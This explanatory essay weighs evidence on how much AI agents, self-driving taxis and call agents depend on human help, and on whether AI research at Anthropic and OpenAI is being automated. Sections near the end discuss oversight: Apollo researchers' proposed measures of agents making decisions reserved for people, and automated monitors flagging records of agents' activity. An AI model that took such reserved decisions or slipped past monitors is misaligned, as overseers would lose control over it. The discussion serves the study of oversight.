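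By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step before it happens and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and watch for problems. Whether Claude seems to need more or less help as its users gain experience therefore depends on whether a researcher counts interruptions or approvals.

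On the public API, people were less involved in complex tasks than in simple ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they mostly stepped in because Claude could not do the work. They had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who supervise less closely. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

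People can also delegate less while models improve. In some conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, users hand over a task and Claude completes it with little discussion. The share of these conversations rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November (Anthropic, 2026). Claude had not become less capable between August and November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as creating files and remembering earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to work alongside Claude.

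### Sorting the reasons

The February study also lists common reasons why Claude Code stopped and why people interrupted it, based on 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. Claude identified and grouped the reasons.

| Why Claude stopped itself | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
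| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They changed what they wanted | 5% |

Missing access and missing approval together account for 12% + 11% = 23% of the occasions when Claude stopped itself. Another 48% were choices and clarifications, mostly requests for direction. The 21% in which Claude stopped to get information or test results could reflect either inability or missing permission. Claude lacks access to what only the user can see on her phone, but it relied on her unnecessarily if it could have run the test itself. The remaining 8% are unexplained, so on this reading, missing ability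 explains at most 21% + 8% = 29% of Claude's stops.

That ceiling assumes that agents offer choices because the decision depends on what the person wants. An agent may offer three ways to fix a fault because they suit different customers, or because it can't tell which one works. If every choice and request for clarification came from a lack of ability, the ceiling would rise to 77%. The true figure is probably much closer to 29%, since even an excellent programmer has to ask what a vague request means.

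Interruptions are stronger evidence of weakness. Up to 49% of them (32% plus 17%) may reflect missing ability, although the 32% includes cases where Claude lacked facts that only the user knew, as well as mistakes it should have avoided. Only 19% clearly reflected preference, and the remaining 32% have no listed reason. None of the listed reasons is missing access or approval, which makes sense because an agent without a password stops by itself.

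### Corrections after the work is done

An independent study suggests that interruptions are only a small part of the correcting that people do. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 18,000 coding-agent sessions from software developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but after 45.7% of turns they used their next message to correct the agent, reject its work or report a failure. Counting only interruptions would miss about nine-tenths of these objections.

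Baumann and colleagues also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic reported. In their data, users interrupted Claude more often than it asked them for clarification, while Anthropic found the reverse. The two groups studied different users, and both used language models to label the conversations. Baumann and colleagues' volunteers were also early adopters working on public software projects, so neither set of figures necessarily applies to Claude's users in general.

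The most common type of user was what Baumann and colleagues call an "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout but corrects the agent's output in detail. Some of those corrections will have been about style rather than mistakes, and 87.5% of sessions still scored at least 50 out of 100 for success. However, only about 59% of the agents' code ended up in what users saved to their projects, which suggests that many of the objections had substance.

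People can also fail to step in when they should. Baumann and colleagues used a program to look for security faults in the code that users saved. It found 0.12 new faults per 1,000 lines where people had written all the code, and 0.47 where agents had written at least 99% of it. Yet users in both groups objected to the agent's work at about the same rate. A user who never corrects an agent may have a very good agent, or may not be able to recognize a security fault.

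### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that a significant *deployment overhang* exists, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It bases this partly on comparing METR's 50% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly five hours, with the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code, which lasted about 42 minutes.

Anthropic warns that these figures are not directly comparable, because a time horizon measures how long a person would work and a turn measures how long Claude works. The horizon was 289 minutes, about seven times 42. Agents usually work several times faster than people, and an agent seven times as fast would finish a 289-minute task in about 42 minutes, which would account for the whole gap. METR's tasks also have no real consequences and no user who might interrupt. The difference between five hours and 42 minutes is therefore very little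 evidence of an overhang.

The steady growth of the longest turns is better evidence. Anthropic argues that if ability alone determined how long Claude worked, these turns should have become suddenly longer whenever a new model came out. Instead their length rose smoothly, as it would if users were gradually learning to trust Claude and giving it bigger jobs. People switch to new models at different times, which would smooth out some of the jumps. But the longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled, and there is no reason to think the models had become weaker. The length of turns therefore depends a great deal on who is using Claude and what they ask for.

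This doesn't yet show that Claude would succeed if people left it alone for longer. The figures from Anthropic's staff come closest, because success rose as interventions fell. But Anthropic released new models between August and December, so the staff may have intervened less because the model had improved, rather than because they were using ability that an older model already had. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it benefits if customers believe they can safely let Claude do more.

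A simple experiment would provide better evidence. Anthropic could ask for volunteers and switch on automatic approval in a random half of their sessions. People who don't know which sessions had automatic approval would then judge the results. If the work were equally good in both halves, the approvals would not have been improving it. Anthropic would need to repeat the experiment in fields such as law and finance, where mistakes are harder to spot, because about half of the tool calls on the public API were for software, where a program can check much of the work.

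### Knowledge that users bring

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who makes the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to itself. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

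The shop's owner would decide what her checkout page should do however skilled her programmer was, so the 70% figure doesn't show that Claude plans badly. The effect of users' expertise is more revealing. Claude rated how well each user seemed to understand the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A typical instruction from a novice led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert.

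Users with more expertise also got better results. In 15% of novices' sessions, Claude judged that the user had succeeded and found firm evidence of it, such as software passing its tests. For users rated intermediate or above, the figure was 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. These figures compare sessions from the same month with similar kinds of work and similar estimated value.

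People seem to bring something Claude lacks, since a user's expertise would matter much less if Claude could supply all the knowledge a task required. Some of it is information no outsider could have, such as how a particular firm closes its accounts. Some is judgment about the subject, such as knowing what to check, which a more capable model could provide. Most of what people bring is not programming skill. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

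Claude rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, which weakens the evidence. It judged expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. If a session was going badly because of Claude's mistakes, even a knowledgeable user might have given confused instructions and looked like a novice. A written test of the user's knowledge before the session would avoid this problem. Anthropic suggests tracking whether the advantage of expertise shrinks over time, which would be a sign that models were beginning to supply the judgment themselves.

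### When the other party hangs up

An agent that phones a business also needs the person who answers to cooperate. Google introduced Duplex in 2018 to book restaurant tables and appointments. It could detect when it couldn't complete a call and signal a human operator. When Google extended Duplex to a new kind of task, experienced operators supervised it in real time until it performed well enough, as Shivam explains in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*.

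In 2019 Google said that people began about a quarter of Duplex calls, and that 15% of the calls the AI began needed a person to intervene. Out of 100 calls, people began about 25 and stepped into about 11 more, so the AI handled about 64 alone. The 15% is the better guide to ability, because the AI has no chance to fail at a call that a person begins. However, if Google gave the hardest calls to people from the start, the 15% makes Duplex look better than it was.

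In September 2026 Meta tested human callers for Muse, its personal agent, shortly after announcing that Muse could phone American businesses. Muse could now hand a request to "a trained human agent", according to an internal post quoted in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026). One employee who tried the feature learned only afterwards that a person had made the call. Another worried that the press would conclude that Meta's AI was not good enough.

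That conclusion may be partly right, but some of the businesses refused to talk to Muse. The Business Times' *Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse* reports that an employee tried to have Muse call his insurer and "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI". Better conversational skills would not have solved that problem. Meta brought in people to overcome such problems. A vice-president wrote that the AI's success rate was lower than the 95% to 98% possible with human callers, but did not say by how much. Meta withdrew the feature for the time being after employees complained about privacy and the lack of disclosure.

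The difference between human and AI success rates reflects both people's refusals to talk to an AI and the AI's mistakes. Suppose Muse makes 100 calls. It succeeds in 70, the business hangs up at once in 20, and Muse misunderstands something in 10. Its overall success rate is 70%, but its rate among businesses willing to talk to it is 70 ÷ 80, or about 88%. Meta says it is working with merchants on the feature, so it could compare human callers with Muse at businesses that have agreed to take calls from an AI. Any remaining difference would be much better evidence about Muse's ability. Meta would also need to record why people hung up, since objecting to machines is a different problem from giving up after long pauses.

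Shopping agents have had similar trouble when they lacked information. When TechCrunch asked Perplexity's shopping service to buy toothpaste in 2024, the first attempt failed after three hours because the shop had run out. A second purchase took eight hours. Perplexity said that people gave "occasional support" so that orders went through on time and the agent did not buy the wrong product. Shivam notes that the agent could identify toothpaste, but it apparently relied on web pages that did not match the shop's actual stock. A human shopper using the same pages would have made the same mistake. It is more worrying that people helped the agent avoid buying the wrong product, because choosing the right one was its job.

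### Advice for driverless taxis

When a driverless taxi meets something it can't interpret, such as a blocked street, it can send a request to a remote helper, who looks at what its sensors show and gives advice. At Waymo, Google's sister company and the largest American operator, the car can accept or reject that advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that helpers respond to requests and do not continuously watch the cars. Only an American team that deals with crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

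*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters to seven companies, found that most of them have remote helpers advise the car rather than drive it. Tesla's staff, however, can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Doing so replaces far more of the car's ability than telling it which lane is open.

A car's request for help usually counts as inability, because the car could not settle the question by itself. But a cautious company can make its cars ask whenever they are slightly unsure, and then many of the answers will only confirm what the car was about to do. We would most like to know how often the advice changes the outcome, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office even how often their helpers intervene.

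Human help can also make things worse. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote helper. Waymo had assured Markey that its cars can reject bad suggestions. The human made the original mistake, but the car also failed to detect it. If a log recorded only "human assistance provided", the incident would look like a person compensating for the car's weakness.

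According to Waymo, about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any given time on 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per helper, but the fleet includes parked cars. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. If they averaged 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 were moving at any given time, or about 23 per helper.

These figures put a limit on how much help the cars can be getting. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week, which comes to

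11,760 × 60 ÷ 400,000 ≈ 1.8 minutes of helper time per ride

Waymo's helpers cannot secretly be driving the cars, because a remote driver would need to be present for the whole journey. It is still unclear how often they intervene. If each request takes a minute, there are nearly two requests per ride if the helpers are busy all the time, or about one every six rides if they are busy a tenth of the time.

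The ratio may have changed since February. The fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars by October, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026), which gives no new count of helpers. The Chinese company WeRide reported 40 cars per helper for 2025, up from 10 a year earlier, and its rival Pony AI reported 20. Elektroniktidningen's *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) treats the number of helpers per car as a measure of how mature the technology is, and adds that WeRide has one helper for every three cars in Saudi Arabia. WeRide's software is unlikely to be more than ten times worse there, so much of the difference probably comes from starting a small service in a new place or from what the Saudi authorities expect.

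### Why disengagement counts mislead

For years, the best-known measure of self-driving ability was miles driven per *disengagement*. California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its roads to report every disengagement, meaning each time the test driver took over for safety reasons or the system switched itself off because of a fault. Journalists used these reports to rank the companies.

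Those rankings depended heavily on where the companies drove. A car might need a takeover once every 10,000 miles on motorways and once every 500 miles in a city centre. One company might drive it 90,000 miles on motorways and 10,000 in the city, while another does the reverse with the same car.

| | Motorway takeovers | City takeovers | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly motorway | 9 | 20 | About 3,450 |
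| Mostly city | 1 | 180 | About 550 |

The first company appears to have a car six times as good, although the cars are identical. It may even be learning less, because it encounters fewer difficult situations.

Test drivers also affect the disengagement count. A nervous driver may grab the wheel when the car was about to brake anyway, and a company that wants a good score can tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which is dangerous. Companies also had to judge which takeovers were related to safety. A taxi with no driver has nobody on board to disengage it. If it stops in the road and requests instructions from a remote helper, the incident may not be counted, even though the taxi needed more help than a test car whose driver took over for two seconds.

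In April 2026, California began requiring companies to report more data on system failures, hard braking, collisions and vehicles that become stuck, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. These are better evidence than takeovers, because a car that blocks a junction has failed whether or not a person comes to help. Comparisons still need to use similar roads.

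### People hidden inside the machine

In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the Habsburg court in Vienna a chess-playing machine that was secretly operated by a strong human player hidden in its cabinet. A wooden figure in Turkish dress sat behind the cabinet, and Kempelen opened the doors to display the clockwork inside. The hidden player followed the game with the help of magnets under the board and moved the figure's arm with levers. The Turk, as the machine became known, beat most of its opponents on tours of Europe and America over the following decades.

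Edgar Allan Poe saw the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, and argued in an 1836 essay that it contained a person. He wrongly assumed that a true chess machine would never lose, but he also noticed that Schlumberger, who travelled with the show, was never in sight while the Turk was playing. When Schlumberger fell ill, the performances stopped. That was strong evidence of a hidden player, because a machine that played by itself could have continued without him.

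Nate, an American start-up, offered an app that was supposed to buy things from any online shop with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million after telling investors that artificial intelligence completed the purchases. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged him with fraud. According to their indictment, hundreds of contractors in the Philippines entered the orders by hand, and the rate of automation was effectively zero. The prosecutors also allege that Saniger restricted access to an internal dashboard showing that rate and told employees it was a trade secret.

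Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto had misled investors. The company had claimed that its system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the vast majority of orders taken by the version Presto developed itself needed a person to step in.

Presto had also advertised that the system handled more than 95% of orders without human intervention. Bloomberg reported in December 2023 that, according to the company's later filings, workers outside the restaurants helped with more than 70% of orders. Both numbers can be true if "human intervention" refers only to help from restaurant staff. The 95% figure is useful to a restaurant owner deciding how many staff to hire, but it doesn't measure what the software could do on its own.

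When a company secretly uses people to do a task it credits to its software, that dependence is strong evidence that the software is weak. A company saves money when software does a job it would otherwise pay someone to do, and it would have little reason to hide human involvement that the law required. Concealment therefore rules out most innocent explanations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 30% chance of secretly using people for the whole task if its software mostly fails, and a 1% chance if its software works. Discovering the hidden workers would then be 30 times as likely if the software failed. If failure and success had seemed equally likely beforehand, the discovery would raise the probability of failure to about 97%.

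The conclusion applies only to the product and period in question. Nate's use of contractors is evidence about its software around 2021, not about whether an agent built on GPT-6 Astra could fill in the same order forms. People behind the scenes may also be training the software. When Facebook (now Meta) launched a digital assistant called M in 2015, it announced that people would train and supervise it. The Business Times cites later estimates that people carried out about 70% of M's tasks. That suggests M was weak, but because Facebook had disclosed the human involvement, users could take it into account when judging M.

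### Records that would settle a doubtful case

Many cases fall between Nate's and that of a shop owner who likes to approve every edit. Muse makes some calls itself and passes others to people, and Waymo's cars do nearly all the driving but request advice from people. Companies usually already have the records that would show how much their systems can do, and the most useful ones cost little to keep.

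A complete log would cover every task and record who or what performed each step and when. It has to include the tasks nobody touched, or we can't calculate how often people intervene. The log should also record what the system was about to do when the person stepped in. If a Waymo helper's advice matched the car's own plan in 95% of cases, the helpers would mostly be confirming the plans of a cautiously programmed car, whereas a 40% match would mean they were supplying a lot of judgment. Reviewers could compare the two plans without knowing which came from the person. They should also check a sample of tasks without interventions for mistakes that nobody noticed.

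The person who intervenes should immediately choose a reason from a list that separates mistakes, missing access, refusals by other people, legal requirements and personal preference. The largest category in Anthropic's list of interruptions combines corrections with missing details, so it would need to be split in two. Someone other than the system and its developer should check a sample of the reasons chosen.

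Payroll records, shift schedules and contractors' invoices are useful when a company won't release its logs. They put an upper limit on how much work people could have done, as the number of helpers at Waymo (70) does. They can also expose a false claim. A company that says its software completes nearly every order has to explain why it pays for thousands of hours of data entry.

An outside auditor can also test a system by deliberately removing the people, as Schlumberger's illness did by accident. If software completes 95% of tasks alone, the chance that it fails three randomly chosen ones in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Three failed toothpaste orders would therefore be enough to discredit the claim, provided that the auditor picked the orders and kept every worker out of the system. This test would be dangerous with taxis in traffic, but an auditor could take the recorded moments when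 cars requested help and run the software forward in a simulator without the helper's answer, to see how many cars would have resolved the situation on their own.

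## Whether the human share of AI research keeps shrinking

An audit can show how much help a system needs now, but finding out whether it needs less than before requires measuring the same kind of work repeatedly. AI research is the best case for this, because AI companies use their systems to build the next ones and have begun to publish how people and machines divide the work. Most of the figures come from these companies, which benefit if customers and investors believe their systems can work alone.

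### Six levels of automation

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's scale of six *automation levels* for research tasks. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL1 and AL2, it helps less than at AL3. At AL3, AI "collaborates". Agents do large parts of the task under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the parts. At AL4, AI "leads". Agents complete most of the task from a high-level request, and people supervise, correct and approve the results. At AL5, AI does the work with no human in the loop.

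Suppose a researcher wants to know whether adding textbooks to the training data makes a model better at arithmetic. At AL3, she picks the textbooks, has an agent write and run the training program, and uses the results to decide what to try next. At AL4, she asks the question and checks the agent's answer. At AL5, the agent would finish the study and the company would use the result without anybody checking it.

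In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of its own research and development on this scale. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Subtracting the 26% that Claude led leaves at least 64% at AL3, so in a typical task Claude did a lot of the work and a person still directed it closely.

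Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The models may misjudge how much a person contributed, since session records don't include what researchers work out in their heads or settle with colleagues. This error would probably inflate the February figure as well as the August one, so it can't easily explain the rise, though a change in what staff write down could. People could test for such a change by rating a sample of tasks from each month without knowing which month each task came from.

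AI's share of the work can also rise while people do as much as before. If a team leads 100 tasks a month and its agents lead 35 extra ones, the agents' share is 26% (35 of 135), though the team's workload hasn't changed. Some of Claude's work is extra in this way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April to reduce one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, and Anthropic lists them among work that would not otherwise have happened.

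Like other autonomy scales, the index reflects both what AI systems can do and what people allow them to do. A company that requires a person to approve every result will record no tasks at AL5, however good its agents are, and managers who come to trust their agents more can move tasks from AL3 to AL4 without any improvement in the model.

### An intern and two rejected results

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration*, the company defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It adds that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

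By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to Pistillo and colleagues. People therefore supplied about 15% of the workdays. That percentage is a very poor measure of who contributed what. An agent that spends a day on a dead end counts as much as one that solves the problem, and OpenAI could lower the human percentage by running more agents. Pistillo and colleagues make the same complaint about counting lines of code.

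A small independent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), looked at the finished research instead. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the team repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol.

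This fits OpenAI's account fairly well. The agents could build and run experiments but couldn't turn them into research that a specialist would accept. There were only two cases, though, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them hard to please. Other specialists, reading human and AI papers without knowing which were which, would be better judges. Newer models have also appeared since July.

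### Research at twice the pace

If AI were taking over much of the research, we would expect it to speed up. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains. The pace of progress must double, so that the company makes as much progress in one year as it would normally make in two. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

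In August 2026 Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures and considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Newer evidence has superseded that conclusion. On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its version of Epoch AI's capabilities index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not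 have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

Five days after METR's report, Anthropic stated in its IPO filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner points out that the company based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, it had stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The doubling is therefore a reasonable estimate for the past year, and Anthropic's declaration is partly a forecast.

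Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. METR warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

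Even if the doubling were certain, it would not show that the research needs people less. METR's interviewees said the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and much less from AI working alone. Similarly, a power saw may let a carpenter build twice as many tables, but he still has to operate it.

The researchers' own impressions don't help much either. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model in October estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR had good reason to be suspicious, because in a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20%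 faster when the tools had slowed them down by 19%.

### Who chooses the questions

The index combines many kinds of work, and people may keep doing some of them much longer than others. Pistillo and colleagues separate *direction-setting*, deciding what to investigate and which experiments to run, from *authorisation*, approving decisions that would be costly or hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. They think companies have handed over these two kinds of decision-making to AI less than any other part of AI research.

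A project Anthropic published in April 2026 shows how far agents can get once someone has set the direction. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents, which devised all their own experiments and shared their findings, reached 97% for about $18,000.

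The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, about ten times as many as two people work in a 40-hour week, so the comparison was not equal. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. People had supplied the topic and written the scoring rules, which let an agent find out within hours whether an idea had worked. Most research has no such score, and inventing one is often a large part of the work.

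Anthropic has also tried to test judgment directly. It picked 129 moments from its researchers' Claude Code sessions when the researcher took a detour that later proved unhelpful. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

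Anthropic cautions that this is not a fair comparison with people, because it chose moments at which the researchers had gone wrong. Suppose researchers choose well in 90 of every 100 decisions, a model chooses well in only 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model will choose well in about 7 of the 10 decisions the researchers got wrong. It will therefore beat them about 70% of the time on the selected moments, even though its judgment is worse overall.

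The comparison between models is more useful, since they all faced the same moments. With only 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the 13-point rise is probably real, but its true size could be much smaller or larger. The judge is another Claude model and may score the kind of step that Claude suggests higher. The test also covers only the next step in an investigation that somebody has already decided to pursue, so a model could become excellent at it and still be unable to identify which investigations are worth starting.

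Anthropic accepts this gap and gives two replies. The first is that most progress in AI comes from trying something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while major new ideas arrive years apart. The second is that research taste may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. The first reply is plausible, but it concerns the speed of research, and people would still set the direction. The second is a guess, though the rise from 51% to 64% supports it a little.

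People may also keep choosing the research questions after models become better at it. A company that spends billions of dollars on computers will want a say in how they are used, however good its models are, and several proposals would use laws or company rules to reserve authorisation for people.

For this reason it helps to measure direction in more than one way. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and worry that companies will hand control of research to systems with bad aims, propose several measures:

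| What to measure | How | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of each kind of task | Levels AL0 to AL5 by category, marking lines of research in which AI leads every task | Ability and permission together |
| Resources under the agents' control | Computing power they can spend on experiments without asking | Permission |
| Decisions reserved for people | A published list | Permission |
| Independence of human judgment | Share of deliberately flawed proposals that people reject | What the people contribute |
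| Broken limits | Each case in which an agent made a reserved decision | How well the limits hold |

Marking whole lines of research addresses a weakness of the overall index, which doesn't show how AI-led tasks are distributed. Suppose two companies each have ten lines of research with ten tasks per line, and AI leads 26 tasks in each company. In the first, those tasks are spread across the lines, so people direct most of the work in every line. In the second, AI leads every task in two lines and six in a third. Both companies would report 26%, but in the second, people only supervise and approve the work in two lines.

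None of these measures shows whether an agent chooses good questions. A company could test this by collecting proposals from its researchers and its agents, hiding who wrote them, giving a random selection equal computing power, and comparing the results a few months later.

### Why a small remainder matters

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a job helps less than people expect, because the rest of the job still takes as long as before. If *p* is the share of the original time that the improved part took, and that part now runs *s* times as fast, then

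speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If a research project used to take people 100 days, and AI takes over 95 days of the work and does it 100 times as fast, AI's share takes 0.95 days. The remaining 5 days of human work are unchanged, so the project takes 5.95 days, about 17 times as fast as before. If AI takes over 99 days of the work instead, the project takes 1.99 days, about 50 times as fast as before.

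| Share of work done 100 times as fast | Overall speed-up | Limit if that work took no time at all | Human share of the time that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 99% |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 92% |
| 95% | 17 | 20 | 84% |
| 99% | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91 | 1,000 | 9% |

AI can therefore do 95% of the research while the human part still takes up most of the time. Making the AI faster then helps little, since even infinitely fast AI would raise the speed-up only from 17 times to 20. Increasing AI's share of the work from 95% to 99% would triple the speed-up. This gives companies a strong reason to remove the last people from the process, and the reason gets stronger as fewer tasks remain for people.

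The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude produces code faster than people can read it. Pistillo and colleagues quote another Anthropic figure, that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Those sessions would finish up to five times faster if people answered instantly. People spend some of that time making careful decisions, and are presumably away from work for some of it.

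But the slow part of a project may not be the human part. Suppose that AI makes researchers 12 times as fast, as Anthropic's staff estimated, but the company's overall progress only doubles. By Amdahl's formula, this would happen if the researchers' work took up about 55% of the original time. The other 45% could be spent waiting for experiments to run, and a company with no human researchers would have to wait for those too.

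Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar number by a different route. A model's capabilities depend both on the computing power that goes into its training and on better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model she uses, progress on algorithms is proportional to

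√(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays on its earlier trend, making progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour, because the speed of progress grows with the square root of labour. She raises this to about 10, since faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. On this account, we should expect progress to only double in speed when researchers work ten times as fast.

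Others get different answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers about 5 times as fast would be enough to double progress. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original time-horizon paper, considers the case in which everything other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If coding took half of a researcher's time, speeding it up could then at most double her output. Progress has no ceiling in Cotra's formula, because enough extra labour can always make up for scarce computing power, but in Amdahl's the part of the work that nobody has speeded up limits progress.

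A task can hold up the work without requiring much skill. If a manager who approves every training run takes three days to do so, those three days count fully in Amdahl's formula, even though the run would have been no worse without her. The formula shows how much human steps slow the work, but not how much they contribute to it.

### New work for people

In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri argue that each attempt to automate people's work creates new human tasks at the edge of what machines can do, so the stock of human tasks is not fixed. They call this the paradox of automation's last mile, because the last stretch before full automation keeps moving as machines improve.

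One of Gray and Suri's examples is an Uber driver who shaves off his beard. The company's software checks drivers by comparing a new photograph with the one on file, and it can't match the two faces. A person in India then looks at both photographs and decides whether he may work that day. That job didn't exist before the software did. It pays by the task and offers hardly any security, which is Gray and Suri's main concern.

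AI research has produced many such jobs. Specialists were needed to write grading criteria for models' answers only once models could attempt specialist questions, and people had to read through the records of misbehaving agents only once companies had agents. Human work has also shifted within the same project, from writing code to reviewing it and then to deciding which experiments should get computing time.

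This is a good reason to doubt any forecast that extends the rise from 1% to 26% until it reaches 100%. Some tasks that will need people in 2028 are not on anybody's list yet, so no index can include them. But Gray and Suri explain why human work continues, which is compatible with a shrinking human share. If a company's output grows tenfold while its staff work the same hours, the human share falls to a tenth even though everybody still has a job.

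The new tasks may also be short-lived. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity each week. AI filters and summarises these further, and people review about 50 of them. Reviewing Claude's code became a large job once Claude wrote most of the code, but by June 2026 an automated Claude reviewer was also reading proposed changes. Anthropic estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

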